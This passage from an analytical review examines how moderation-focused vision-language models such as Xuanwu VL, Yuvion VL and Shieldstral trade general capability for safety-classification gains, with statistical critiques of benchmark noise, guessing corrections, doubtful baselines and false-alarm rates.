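A developer can instead take the most probable token every time, as Zhang and colleagues did when they tested how well models read disguised text. This makes a score more repeatable, but not necessarily more precise. Miller shows that it can turn a 60 per cent chance of a right answer into a certain success and a 40 per cent chance into a certain failure, so the score depends more heavily on which questions the test includes. A small change in the weights could also flip many answers where the chance of being right was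 close to even.

Repeating the training adds more variation. Sida Wang examined pairs of models trained identically except for the random seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, although on another, HellaSwag, fewer did. A significant difference between two checkpoints therefore shows that those two sets of weights perform differently, but training again with the same recipe might not reproduce the difference.

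The closest Xuanwu comes to repeated training is three mid-training runs with different image encoders. Their multimodal averages ranged from 61.68 to 62.63, a spread almost three times the 0.34-point gain that Zhang and colleagues report for mid-training. Some of that spread presumably comes from the encoders, so it is an imperfect guide to how much repeated runs would vary. Moderation recall varied by 1.74 points across the three runs, far less than its 37.33-point gain.

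Prompts and answer extraction can matter even more, and a larger test doesn't reduce their effect. Harmon and colleagues tested base models using a chat-style prompt with no examples, and found what looked like large forgetting in models with extra training on code. Much of it disappeared when they added a few worked examples to the prompt. InternVL's drop on MATH after post-training is probably another case, since it is almost fifteen standard errors, far too large for sampling error to explain.

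Ordinary error bars leave out much of this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Solomon Messing found standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60 per cent too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. It is unclear how well this applies to multiple-choice tests with a fixed answer key. If it did, Xuanwu's gain on MMLU would still be more than four standard errors, but its fall on GSM8K would be less than two.

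The *Calibrated Instrument* paper also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so there is no true difference to find. Developers could do this for checkpoints with little compute by running one checkpoint twice with different seeds or slightly different prompts. A change between two training stages should not count as a gain or a loss if it is no larger than the change between those two runs.

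### Many tests at once

Zhang and colleagues report sixteen general tests. If training had changed nothing and each test independently had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 56 per cent. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With sixteen tests, a change has to reach about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. The gains on MMLU and IFEval are well above this threshold, while the later fall on GSM8K is roughly at it.

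Averaging the tests avoids singling out the most striking result, but it gives small tests as much weight as large ones. For Xuanwu's nine-test text average, the standard error of a change is about one point, and HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MBPP contribute more than three quarters of the variance. The average rises 4.18 points during mid-training, well above the standard error. Without IFEval, the rise is 1.73 points, which is less than two standard errors. MMLU therefore provides almost all the evidence for a general recovery in text ability.

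### Correcting for guesses

A multiple-choice score includes lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. If the accuracy is a, the wrong answers make up 1 − a of the test. For every k − 1 wrong guesses there should be one lucky one, so

lucky guesses = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

known = a − (1 − a) / (k − 1) = (ka − 1) / (k − 1)

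MMLU questions have four options, so subtracting a third of a model's error rate from its score corrects for answers it got right by guessing. This lowers the pre-trained InternVL checkpoint's score from 66.77 to 55.7 per cent and the pre-trained Xuanwu's from 57.10 to 42.8 per cent. The gap between them grows from 9.67 to 12.9 points because the lower-scoring model gets more answers right by guessing. With four options, the correction always enlarges a gap by a third, provided both models score above chance. This gap is between two separately trained models, so it does not measure forgetting in Xuanwu. During mid-training, Xuanwu's corrected score rose from 42.8 to 51.5 per cent.

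On GPQA Diamond, the formula gives a share slightly below zero for Xuanwu both before and after mid-training, which Harmon and colleagues would count as zero. They report this share beside each measurement of forgetting because it is the most a model could lose.

Guesses also create false changes on individual questions. To estimate how many, Harmon and colleagues multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards:

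F by chance = (1 − a before) × (1 − a after) / (k − 1)

They subtract this from the observed F and treat any negative result as zero. The estimate for backward transfer is the same. Suppose a model falls from 80 to 70 per cent on a four-option test and gains no new right answers. Then F is 10 per cent, the chance estimate is 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.3 / 3), and the corrected forgetting is 8 per cent. The paper gives about 6 per cent for this example, which does not follow from its formulas.

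The correction appears too small in one important case. Suppose a model knows the same 42.8 per cent of answers before and after training, and guesses afresh at the other 57.2 per cent each time. It will guess right before training and wrong after on 1/4 × 3/4 of the guessed questions, or 10.7 per cent of the test. The formula subtracts only 6.1 per cent, so the model appears to have forgotten 4.6 per cent of the test when it has forgotten nothing. This happens because the formula uses the error rate for the whole test, 42.9 per cent, but the model's guesses are wrong 75 per cent of the time. With four options, this false forgetting can reach 4.7 per cent of the test.

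Real models probably show less of this noise, because two related checkpoints often make the same guess. Harmon and colleagues came close to a null test with Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that its last round of training seems to have barely changed. They found 1.3 per cent forgetting and 1.4 per cent backward transfer, where entirely fresh guessing on four-option questions would leave about 3 per cent of each. They also tried a stricter measure that counts only questions where two runs of each model agree, and it correlated strongly with the corrected figures. Comparisons between models are therefore fairly trustworthy, but a reported forgetting of 2 or 3 per cent could still be mostly noise.

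### Forgetting in published models

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 pairs of models, comparing each model before and after further training. The first version of the study, from October 2025, used twelve benchmarks. The version published at ICLR 2026 uses eighteen, including six made up of mathematics problems with free-form answers. They ran each test at least three times and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. They call forgetting low if it is below 10 per cent of the test, moderate from 10 to 20 per cent, and high above 20 per cent.

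The closest cases to moderation training are Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which the Qwen Team made by continuing the pretraining of general models on code and mathematics. The table's last column divides forgetting by the share of questions the model answered correctly beforehand.

| Model | Known before (% of test) | Forgetting (% of test) | Backward transfer (% of test) | Share of known answers forgotten (%) |
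|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 71.8 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 74.6 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 21 |

The 7B coding model's losses exceed its gains by only 1.4 points, but it forgot about an eighth of what it had known. The mathematics model did worse, and its losses were largest in subjects far from mathematics, at 20.0 per cent of the liberal arts test and 17.8 per cent of the culture questions. Its backward transfer in the liberal arts was only 1.6 per cent.

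Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget slightly less. The raw figures for the coding models hardly support this, since forgetting rises from 3B to 14B and then falls at 32B. The pattern is clearer when forgetting is measured as a share of each model's initial knowledge. These are all text-only models trained on very large corpora, so the percentages may not apply to a VLM with a short mid-training stage.

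General instruction tuning caused about as much forgetting as continued pretraining on code (6.7 to 8.5 per cent for Qwen2.5), but produced more backward transfer, especially in mathematics. Narrow training of a model that was already instruction-tuned caused the most forgetting. It reached 28.8 per cent of the test for OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model, and 14.9 and 17.7 per cent for two code-reasoning models. Forgetting was 2.9 per cent for OpenThinker2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a broader mix of data. These models also differ in size, starting point and amount of data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of breadth. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did not differ systematically.

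Some of the drop in scores came from how the models formatted their answers. The code-reasoning models sometimes put the answer inside a program or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. When Harmon and colleagues used another language model to extract the answers, the worst outliers improved but the overall trends stayed the same.

They also tried to repair the forgetting with model merging, which needs little compute and averages the weights of the models before and after training, but it mostly failed. Four mixtures of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and its base model showed between 6.1 and 15.3 per cent forgetting, depending on the mixture and on which of the two models served as the reference. Mixtures with OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. Merging improved only the original OpenThinker, and only slightly.

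The likely reason is how far training had moved the weights. Harmon and colleagues found that the change was 87 per cent of the size of the original weights for the coding model, about 20 per cent for OpenThinker3 and 1.8 per cent for OpenThinker. An average of two very different sets of weights may not work like either one. Merging might therefore work better after a short, gentle stage such as Xuanwu's mid-training, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a merged model or how far the weights moved.

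## What did Yuvion VL lose in exchange for its safety gains?

Yuvion VL's average on 23 general tests fell by 2.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the version, while its average on twelve safety and e-commerce tests rose by 11.2 to 12.6. Scores for factual knowledge and school arithmetic mostly held up, but scores for common-sense reasoning in English and close comparison of images fell much more than the average. The safety gains are probably real, but more than half of the rise comes from two tests that contain no safe items.

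### The pipeline and its starting point

*Yuvion VL* describes models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Reasoning version, which writes out its reasoning first. Qiu and colleagues compare these versions with the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL at the same size, so the models before and after training belong to one family, unlike Xuanwu and InternVL.

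Continued pretraining comes first. It uses general and risk-related image captions, with the vision encoder frozen. The pipeline then splits into two branches.

The Instruct branch trains the whole model on moderation tasks, then applies Confuse-then-Contrast Fine-Tuning. The developers find images the model misclassifies, work out which categories it confuses them with, and put several look-alike images into one prompt for the model to tell apart. These prompts get 70 per cent of the weight in the loss, and ordinary single-image examples get the rest. On GQA, a general test of visual reasoning, the model scored 70.16 with the full method and 51.42 when the developers dropped the single-image examples and stopped shuffling the images. They give no GQA score from before this step, so even the full method may have lowered the score.

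The Reasoning branch fine-tunes the model on worked reasoning, then updates the whole model with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data include samples replayed from Yuvion's own continued pretraining corpus. These protect what the model learned at that stage, including its moderation knowledge, but not everything Qwen3-VL knew before.

To limit forgetting, Qiu and colleagues also mix in general data covering conversations, visual mathematics, document reading and questions about images. A text-only portion contains both general and safety text, with the safety text coming from the companion language model described in *Yuvion LLM* (2026). They publish no amounts or proportions, so outsiders cannot compare the mix with Xuanwu's.

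The Yuvion VL paper also doesn't specify which Qwen3-VL checkpoint training started from. The companion language model began as an instruct model, but the paper mentions only a "base model" for the VLM. If both branches came from one continued pretraining run, as the paper implies, that run can't have started from both Qwen3-VL Instruct and Qwen3-VL Thinking. At least one of the two comparisons is then with a related checkpoint, not the one training started from.

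If Yuvion VL started from a checkpoint that had not yet had Qwen's post-training, some of its measured loss in both comparisons could come from weaker general training rather than from the safety data. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, that post-training included about 1.2 million fine-tuning samples, a third of them text-only, followed by distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one) and reinforcement learning.

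### The three-point budget

Qiu and colleagues allow the average score on general tests to fall by at most three percentage points. If it falls further, the developers must rebalance the post-training data before the model can go on to the safety tests. Qiu and colleagues also require each general test score to stay within a "tight margin" of the base model's, but don't say how tight.

| Version | General average, 23 tests | Change | Safety average, 12 tests | Change |
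|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 80.2 → 77.8 | −2.4 | 63.7 → 76.1 | +12.4 |
| 8B Reasoning | 81.7 → 78.1 | −3.6 | 63.2 → 75.8 | +12.6 |
| 32B Instruct | 83.6 → 81.0 | −2.6 | 65.7 → 76.9 | +11.2 |
| 32B Reasoning | 84.9 → 82.3 | −2.6 | 65.2 → 76.7 | +11.5 |

The 8B Reasoning model loses more general capability than the budget allows. Qiu and colleagues describe drops of two to three points for the other three versions but do not discuss this one. They report no rebalancing and publish its safety scores beside the others. If the model was actually trained from Qwen3-VL Instruct, its drop would be only 2.1 points, but they compared it with a different model.

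Yuvion VL almost certainly lost some general capability. Across its four versions, scores fell in 77 of 92 before-and-after comparisons, rose in 14 and stayed the same in one. Many of the individual changes are small enough to be chance, but chance alone would not produce so many declines. The larger model did not clearly retain more, since the 32B Instruct version lost slightly more than the 8B Instruct version.

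### Losses on individual tests

The next table shows the changes on ten of the 23 tests, in percentage points.

| Test | What it tests | 8B Instruct | 8B Reasoning | 32B Instruct | 32B Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | common sense: which of two options completes a sentence | −7.8 | −11.9 | −9.3 | −9.9 |
| BLINK | fine visual perception, often across several images | −9.2 | −6.2 | −4.2 | −8.0 |
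| MMStar | general image understanding | −4.5 | −4.7 | −5.0 | −5.8 |
| TAL-SCQ5K-CN | multiple-choice mathematics in Chinese | −4.5 | −3.3 | −6.5 | −10.1 |
| GSM8K-ZH | school arithmetic in Chinese | +0.1 | −1.9 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| Xiezhi-CN | academic knowledge, in Chinese | −0.2 | +1.0 | −1.8 | +1.4 |
| Xiezhi-EN | academic knowledge, in English | −0.6 | −13.0 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science, in English | −2.2 | −16.0 | −1.6 | −0.4 |
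| HallusionBench | resisting visual illusions and false assumptions | −3.8 | −1.8 | −5.5 | +11.6 |
| MMMU | university-level questions with figures | −3.3 | −8.2 | +3.3 | −18.2 |

WinoGrande shows the most consistent large loss. The raw scores understate it, because each question has two options and random guessing would score about 50 per cent. After the correction for guessing that Harmon and colleagues use, the 8B Instruct model's score fell from 51.8 to 36.2 per cent, a net loss of almost a third. Scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, barely changed in either Instruct version, so the two-option format does not seem to be the cause.

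The loss on BLINK is surprising, since Confuse-then-Contrast training has the model compare similar images. Perhaps the model learned to look for the differences that matter in moderation and became worse at noticing others. This can explain at most part of the loss, because BLINK scores also fell in the Reasoning versions, and their branch does not include the contrast training.

The 8B Reasoning model exceeded the budget because of two tests, OpenBookQA and Xiezhi-EN. Without them, its average would have fallen by about 2.5 points. Both drops are far too large to be sampling error, but they probably don't mean that the model lost the knowledge being tested. It gained a point on the Chinese version of Xiezhi and 2.7 points on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures. It lost an average of 10.0 points on the four English text tests and 2.0 on the six Chinese ones. It may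 have failed to put its English answers in a form the scoring program could read, or reasoning data mostly in Chinese may have weakened its English. Reading a sample of the wrong answers would probably settle this.

Qiu and colleagues report two more losses only in an appendix. These are on in-house tests of translation and of reading text in varied scenes, which they leave out of the main results because the Qwen3-VL Thinking models score very low on them. The Instruct versions lost just over eight points on translation at both sizes, and a little over three on reading text. The loss in reading text matters because the model has to find small print in product photographs.

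### Two doubtful baselines

The largest reported fall in the comparison, 18.2 points on MMMU at 32B Reasoning, is based on a baseline score of 88.2 that is almost certainly wrong. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives 78.1 for that baseline model and 80.6 for the largest Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters. A score of 88.2 would also be higher than that of any commercial model Qiu and colleagues tested, the best of which reached 83.3. The 88.2 may be a typo for 78.2, or the model's AI2D score, also 88.2, copied by mistake. With Qwen's figure, the fall is 8.1 points.

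The MMMU scores are also too imprecise to show small changes. Ten of the twelve that Qiu and colleagues publish correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 150, the size of the benchmark's small development set. The two exceptions are the baselines for the Thinking models. Qiu and colleagues therefore seem to have tested most models on 150 questions and taken the Thinking baselines from a larger set. With 150 questions, the standard error of a difference between two models is more than five points. The 3.3-point fall at 8B Instruct and the 3.3-point rise at 32B Instruct are smaller than that, at five questions each, so neither is evidence of a real change.

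The HallusionBench comparison has the opposite error. Qiu and colleagues call the 32B Reasoning version's 11.6-point gain striking and credit it to safety training. They use a baseline score of 56.3, but Qwen's report gives 67.4, which would reduce the gain to 0.5 points. Differences in testing probably don't explain the discrepancy, because the two sets of baseline scores differ by at most 2.5 points on six other tests. The other three versions of Yuvion VL scored lower than their baselines on HallusionBench.

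The two errors almost cancel because one baseline is about 10 points too high and the other about 11 too low. Correcting both would change the 32B Thinking average by less than a tenth of a point, so the average loss would still be about 2.6 points, but where that loss appears would change considerably.

### How large are the safety gains?

All four versions score 99.6 or 100 on MM-SafetyBench. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of safety classifiers, lists the benchmark as 100 per cent unsafe, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 100.

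A perfect score may be a bad sign. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark by asking GPT-4 for questions that OpenAI's usage policy would not let it answer. About a quarter of the questions (406 of 1,680) are requests for legal, financial or health advice, and Liu and colleagues describe their key phrases as "typically not harmful". To score 100, Yuvion VL had to label every such question in its test sample unsafe. Many platforms would count some of those labels as false alarms.

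Qiu and colleagues also trained on part of the benchmark. They kept about 329 questions for testing and used the remaining 4,000 or so text-image pairs for training. Many of these pairs use the same stock wording, a statement that the image shows a phrase and a request for detailed steps, so the model could learn to react to the wording alone. *Omni-UBench* tests this directly by pairing similar wording with harmless pictures, and it found that existing safety classifiers were over-sensitive to such patterns. That comparison did not include Yuvion VL.

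HOD, a dataset of harmful objects, has the same weakness. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Harmful Object Detection*, collected more than 10,000 images by searching for alcohol, blood, cigarettes, guns, insulting gestures and knives. Even the images they call "normal" contain a harmful object, one that is easy to see. Yuvion's developers tested on 200 images from each of the six categories and trained on the other 9,400 or so.

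The HOD score of Yuvion VL 8B Instruct rose from 31.8 to 92.8. But the prompt is only whether an image contains anything "harmful, unsafe, or inappropriate", with no indication that a glass of beer counts. A general model can't infer this from the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.4. Much of the 61-point gain probably comes from learning the dataset's definition of harm. That is useful for a platform that uses the same definition, but stating the definition in the prompt might have produced some of the gain.

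Together, the two tests account for about two thirds of the safety gain at 8B Instruct. Without them, the average rose from 67.2 to 72.1, a gain of 4.9 points, compared with 12.4 across all twelve tests. The other versions gained 5.0 to 5.6 points on the same ten tests. These averages slightly understate Yuvion VL's safety gains, because four of the ten are e-commerce tests, such as estimating a product's price, and scores on these hardly changed at 8B Instruct. On the six remaining public safety tests, that version gained an average of 8.4 points.

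Some of this gain also comes from training on the same datasets used in the tests. Qiu and colleagues trained Yuvion VL on other parts of MMHS (hateful tweets), EVADE-Bench (disguised product listings) and ProGuard, then compared it with commercial models that presumably were not trained on them. They mention no training on the other three datasets, Hateful Memes, LlavaGuard and UnsafeBench. On these, the average gain was 8.2 points for 8B Instruct and 9.7 for 32B Instruct, but only about 4.5 for the Reasoning versions. These gains are probably the best public estimates of what the training achieved, although the developers may have used the official training sets here too.

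The ProGuard results show how fragile the scores can be. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a dataset of 87,000 samples containing text, images or both, each labeled safe or unsafe. Yuvion was trained on a random nine-tenths of them and tested on the rest. Three versions rose to about 95, but 32B Instruct fell from 84.7 to 67.5. With some 8,700 test samples, a drop that large can't be sampling error, and Qiu and colleagues do not comment on it.

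Too many false alarms could explain the fall, since 32B Instruct also has near-perfect scores on the two tests without safe items. However, it has the best scores of any model on LlavaGuard and UnsafeBench, which include safe images. The prompt's wording might be the cause instead. On ProGuard, the model must answer "Yes" if the content breaks mainland Chinese standards, whereas on most of the other tests it must answer "safe" or "unsafe". False-alarm rates for each test would help decide between these explanations, but the published results don't include them.

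### Reinforcement learning and the missing measurements

Reinforcement learning does not seem to have caused the general losses. Qiu and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer each candidate prompt five times, kept the prompts where the quality of its answers varied most, and trained on the easier ones first. Training this way on 6 per cent of the data reached an accuracy of 63.5 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for training on all of it.

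In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning raised the safety average from 84.2 to 85.6 and the general average from 65.3 to 65.9. These averages must cover different tests from the 23 above, where every version scores at least 77. In another run, which used public data for training safety classifiers, the general average rose from 69.3 to 69.7. Both general gains are too small to count as improvements, but a stage that did serious damage should have lowered the average. The rewards may have helped, because they covered general tasks such as locating objects in a picture, whereas Xuanwu's covered only disguised spam.

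That second run also suggests that much of the gain on ProGuard depends on having trained on ProGuard. Before the run, the Reasoning model scored 77.9 on ProGuard, slightly below the 80.1 and 80.6 of the two Qwen3-VL Thinking models. After training on data from other sources, it reached 82.1, still far below the 95 in the main results. Qiu and colleagues do not give the model's size or say whether the test samples were the same, so the 82.1 and the 95 may not be directly comparable.

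If reinforcement learning was harmless, the Reasoning versions lost general ability during continued pretraining or fine-tuning. The paper has no scores for the checkpoint after continued pretraining alone, so we can't tell which stage was responsible. Scores on WinoGrande, BLINK and MMStar fell in both branches, which would make sense if continued pretraining, the first stage they share, caused the drops. But both branches were also fine-tuned on moderation data, which could have had the same effect.

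None of the 23 general tests involves writing code. The Qwen Team had tested Qwen3-VL on several coding benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, so Alibaba had a precedent for such a comparison. The omission matters more because Qiu and colleagues do not include code in their list of general data types. The published scores therefore don't show whether Yuvion VL kept its parent's coding ability or lost a good deal of it.

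## When does the loss matter for a moderation model?

A loss of general ability matters little if a moderation model applies one fixed set of rules, but much more if it has to follow new rules or talk to users. The general skill that moderation seems to need is reading an instruction and applying it to a picture. There is no good evidence that it needs coding or mathematics.

### Fixed rules and changing rules

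A platform can arguably ignore the loss if its model only labels posts, because that work never requires writing a Python function or solving an equation, and the platform can keep the original model for any work that does. Xuanwu VL-2B gained 37 points of moderation recall during mid-training, and a loss of a few points on MATH looks small by comparison.

Losing general capabilities may matter for a moderation model because the task changes. Platforms revise their rules, new kinds of abuse appear, and a post that one platform removes may be allowed on another. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on a guardrail model (a model that screens content for safety), requires the model to enforce every rule in the policy it receives, but allows it to label a harm "safe" if the policy does not cover it. The right answer then depends on text the model may never have seen, so the model must be able to follow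 instructions as well as recognize harmful content.

### Training on a single policy

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, built SafeEditBench to test this. They took unsafe images and had an image editor change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five policies, ranging from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which forbids even an ordinary embrace. L3 and L4 are close to common norms. The overall score averages F1 on the other four policies with accuracy on L1, where no image counts as unsafe.

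Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no moderation training, scored 48.68, higher than all six existing guardrail models in the comparison. The best of those, LlavaGuard-7B, scored 44.16. The test is small, though. Piao and colleagues describe 62 pairs of images, and the published L1 accuracies all correspond to whole numbers out of 118 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of more than four points.

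The next table compares the general model with QwenGuard-7B, a guardrail model fine-tuned on the LlavaGuard dataset under that dataset's own policy. The last column shows a model that Piao and colleagues trained on the same data with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | QwenGuard-7B | Reinforcement learning, same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's own test | 57.08 | 84.57 | 71.78 |
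| UnsafeBench | 41.71 | 43.56 | 62.39 |
| SafeEditBench | 48.68 | 32.76 | 45.59 |
| MMMU | 45.00 | 36.00 | 45.33 |
| RealWorldQA | 68.50 | 57.00 | 68.37 |
| BLINK | 54.66 | 12.05 | 53.60 |
| MMT-Bench | 59.55 | 38.89 | 60.76 |
| Average of the last four | 56.92 | 35.98 | 57.02 |

QwenGuard does very well on the test that matches its training data and badly almost everywhere else. Its general average is 21 points lower than the general model's, and BLINK accounts for about half of that gap. Its BLINK score of 12.05 is lower than random guessing among four options would give, so weaker visual ability alone can't explain it. Piao and colleagues show an example in which QwenGuard answers a multiple-choice question with a long JSON safety report instead of a letter.

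Some of this loss is therefore in the model's habit of answering rather than in its knowledge. This is still a serious fault in a moderation model, because the same rigidity appears in its safety decisions. QwenGuard marked a museum exhibit as unsafe under a policy that explicitly allowed historical and educational displays of firearms.

A narrow set of labels could have caused both the loss of general ability and the poor transfer to new policies, so these results don't establish that the loss caused the poor transfer. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept its general scores but did no better than the untrained model on SafeEditBench. This suggests that keeping general ability isn't enough for following new policies, though it may be necessary.

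Piao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL on one policy at a time. After supervised fine-tuning on L1, where every training label was "safe", the model called everything safe and scored zero on the other four policies. Training on L4 is a fairer test. It raised F1 on L4 from 70.87 to 73.68 but lowered F1 on the stricter L5 from 70.34 to 58.41. Training on L5 raised the L5 score to 84.35 and slightly raised the scores on L3 and L4. The L1 drop amounts to only eight images and the L2 drop to 1.4 points, though Piao and colleagues report both as severe.

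### A changed rule in the prompt

*Yuvion VL* (Qiu et al.) reports four in-house tests of whether the model can apply a revised moderation rule given in the prompt instead of the one it learned in training. Two tests use text alone and two combine text with images.

| Test | 8B Instruct | 8B Reasoning | 32B Instruct | 32B Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, image and text | 62.2 → 56.0 | 58.0 → 66.1 | 58.6 → 48.3 | 56.0 → 62.5 |
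| English, image and text | 56.8 → 54.7 | 60.7 → 65.6 | 57.6 → 54.9 | 56.0 → 65.2 |
| Chinese, text only | 71.3 → 89.6 | 66.2 → 88.6 | 77.6 → 87.7 | 69.4 → 90.8 |
| English, text only | 69.5 → 82.1 | 69.5 → 85.4 | 70.8 → 86.6 | 80.1 → 86.3 |

All versions became much better at applying changed rules to text. With images, the Reasoning versions also improved, but the Instruct versions got worse. 32B Instruct fell the most, by 10.3 points in Chinese, which left it 19 points behind GPT-5.4. But the same model rose from 39.2 to 97.4 on Alibaba's in-house test of security audits, which are the platform's usual work.

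Scores on the general suite would not have predicted these results. The 8B Reasoning version had the largest general loss of the four versions, at 3.6 points, but improved on all four tests. The two 32B versions each lost 2.6 points on the general average, but one improved on images and the other got worse.

One possible cause is the contrast training, which only the Instruct versions received. Practice with fixed categories may have made them favor the rule they learned over the rule in the prompt. The other versions write out their reasoning, which may also help because they can restate the new rule before they answer. Qiu and colleagues don't test either explanation. They also don't publish the number of questions, so the drops of two to three points in English could be due to chance.

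### A new kind of violation

Domain training can also help a model with problems it has not met before. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Domain-Adaptive Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models*, continued the training of two seven-billion-parameter models on short videos from TikTok. They covered three issues (sexually suggestive content, unoriginal content and fake engagement) and used three types of data, which another model generated:

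- captions that describe a video with a particular issue in mind;
- questions and answers based on the moderation guidelines, which the team had broken down into simple sub-questions, such as whether private body parts are exposed;
- worked reasoning that goes through the sub-questions and reaches a verdict.

The data contained 920,000 samples, drawn from 100,000 videos per issue, before the team removed reasoning and answers that contradicted human labels. In the most successful recipe, they first trained the image encoder and connector on captions alone, then the whole model on all three types of data. They tested this model on 1,000 videos per issue, including a fourth issue, shocking graphic content, which was not in the training data.

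| Accuracy without further training (%) | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive content | 70.68 → 80.65 | 74.23 → 80.75 |
| Unoriginal content | 49.60 → 80.46 | 51.69 → 76.09 |
| Fake engagement | 48.66 → 71.13 | 53.82 → 76.00 |
| Shocking graphic content (unseen) | 71.19 → 77.20 | 74.92 → 73.89 |

On the unseen issue, LLaVA-OneVision gained six points, about three standard errors. Qwen2.5-VL lost one point, which is well within chance. Only the model that started out weaker benefited. However, Qwen's scores may be too low, because the scoring used only the first token and Qwen sometimes gave a wrong answer followed by a correct explanation.

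Wang, Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on labelled examples of the new issue. Accuracy was 89.86 per cent without the domain pretraining and 95.14 per cent with it. With the pretraining and half the labelled examples, it was 95.35 per cent. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen violating video a higher score than an acceptable one, rose only from 99.18 to 99.31 per cent. Both models ranked the videos almost perfectly, so most of the accuracy gain probably comes from where the cut-off between "safe" and "unsafe" fell. There is no result for the original model with half the examples, so it is unclear how much labelling the pretraining saves.

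The study includes no general benchmarks, so it can't show whether these models transferred well because they kept their general ability or despite losing it. It does suggest that the form of the domain data matters. Sub-questions and reasoning teach a model how a guideline leads to a verdict, which a bare "safe" or "unsafe" label doesn't do.

### Rules written as questions

Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, takes this idea further. The platform writes its rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post promotes physical violence, and supplies it along with the post. The model's score is

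s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the values the model computes for the tokens "yes" and "no". By default, the model flags a post if the score exceeds 0.5. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the August 2026 announcement, gives the reason for this design: a model trained on fixed policy labels learns only those policies and doesn't generalise to new ones.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes about 54.1 million training samples. The most distinctive 4.4 million come from a language model that rewrote harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text appears twice in the training data, once with a question about the broken rule (answer "yes") and once with a question about the related rule (answer "no"). Shieldstral could not answer both correctly just by recognising that the text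 was harmful, so it had to use the question too.

Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3 per cent on a separately designed test set of 52 detailed categories, with examples generated by different language models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a much larger model that reasons before it answers, reached 94.1. On a validation set with the same categories, training on public safety data alone gave 61.1, adding the generated pairs gave 84.4, and averaging the weights of several checkpoints gave 88.7.

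A model can get a high F1 on this validation set without being able to tell violations from other items. The untrained model never answered "yes" and was right 37.8 per cent of the time, so the other 62.2 per cent of items must be violations. A model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 76.7, well above the 61.1 for public data alone.

Mistral's general instruction-following model made up 10 per cent of the averaged checkpoint. Calvi and colleagues conclude that general instruction following helps with safety classification, but their figures support this only weakly. Adding the general model raised F1 from 61.1 to 65.3 for the checkpoint trained on public data, but only from 84.4 to 84.6 for the one also trained on the generated pairs. Perhaps the pairs had already taught the model to read the question, so the general model added little.

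Shieldstral did much worse on real posts. Majumdar and colleagues tested it in their September 2026 study of Bluesky, with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. They used four sets of 1,000 posts: random posts, posts Bluesky had already labelled, unlabelled posts that resemble the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations, none of which broke the rules. Two of the researchers judged every post independently, and a third settled disagreements.

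| Model | F1, random posts | F1, similar to labelled posts | F1, labelled posts | Random posts flagged (%) | Harmless posts flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 7.49 | 4.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout (its general counterpart) | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 6.68 | 1.97 |
| Shieldstral | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 34.21 | 7.25 |
| Mistral (its general counterpart) | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 9.72 | 1.55 |

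Neither safety model beat its general counterpart on any of the sets. Shieldstral flagged about a third of the random posts, but the researchers judged that only 2.7 per cent broke the rules. It found nearly all the violations, but about 93 per cent of its flags were false alarms. The random posts included so few violations that small differences in recall mean little, but the difference between flagging 34 and 10 per cent of all posts is too large to be chance.

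This problem is hard to see in a test set where most items are violations. The prompt may also cause part of the problem, since Shieldstral was trained on one short question at a time and Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long. A platform could ask about each rule separately or raise the cut-off above 0.5, and either might remove many of the false alarms.

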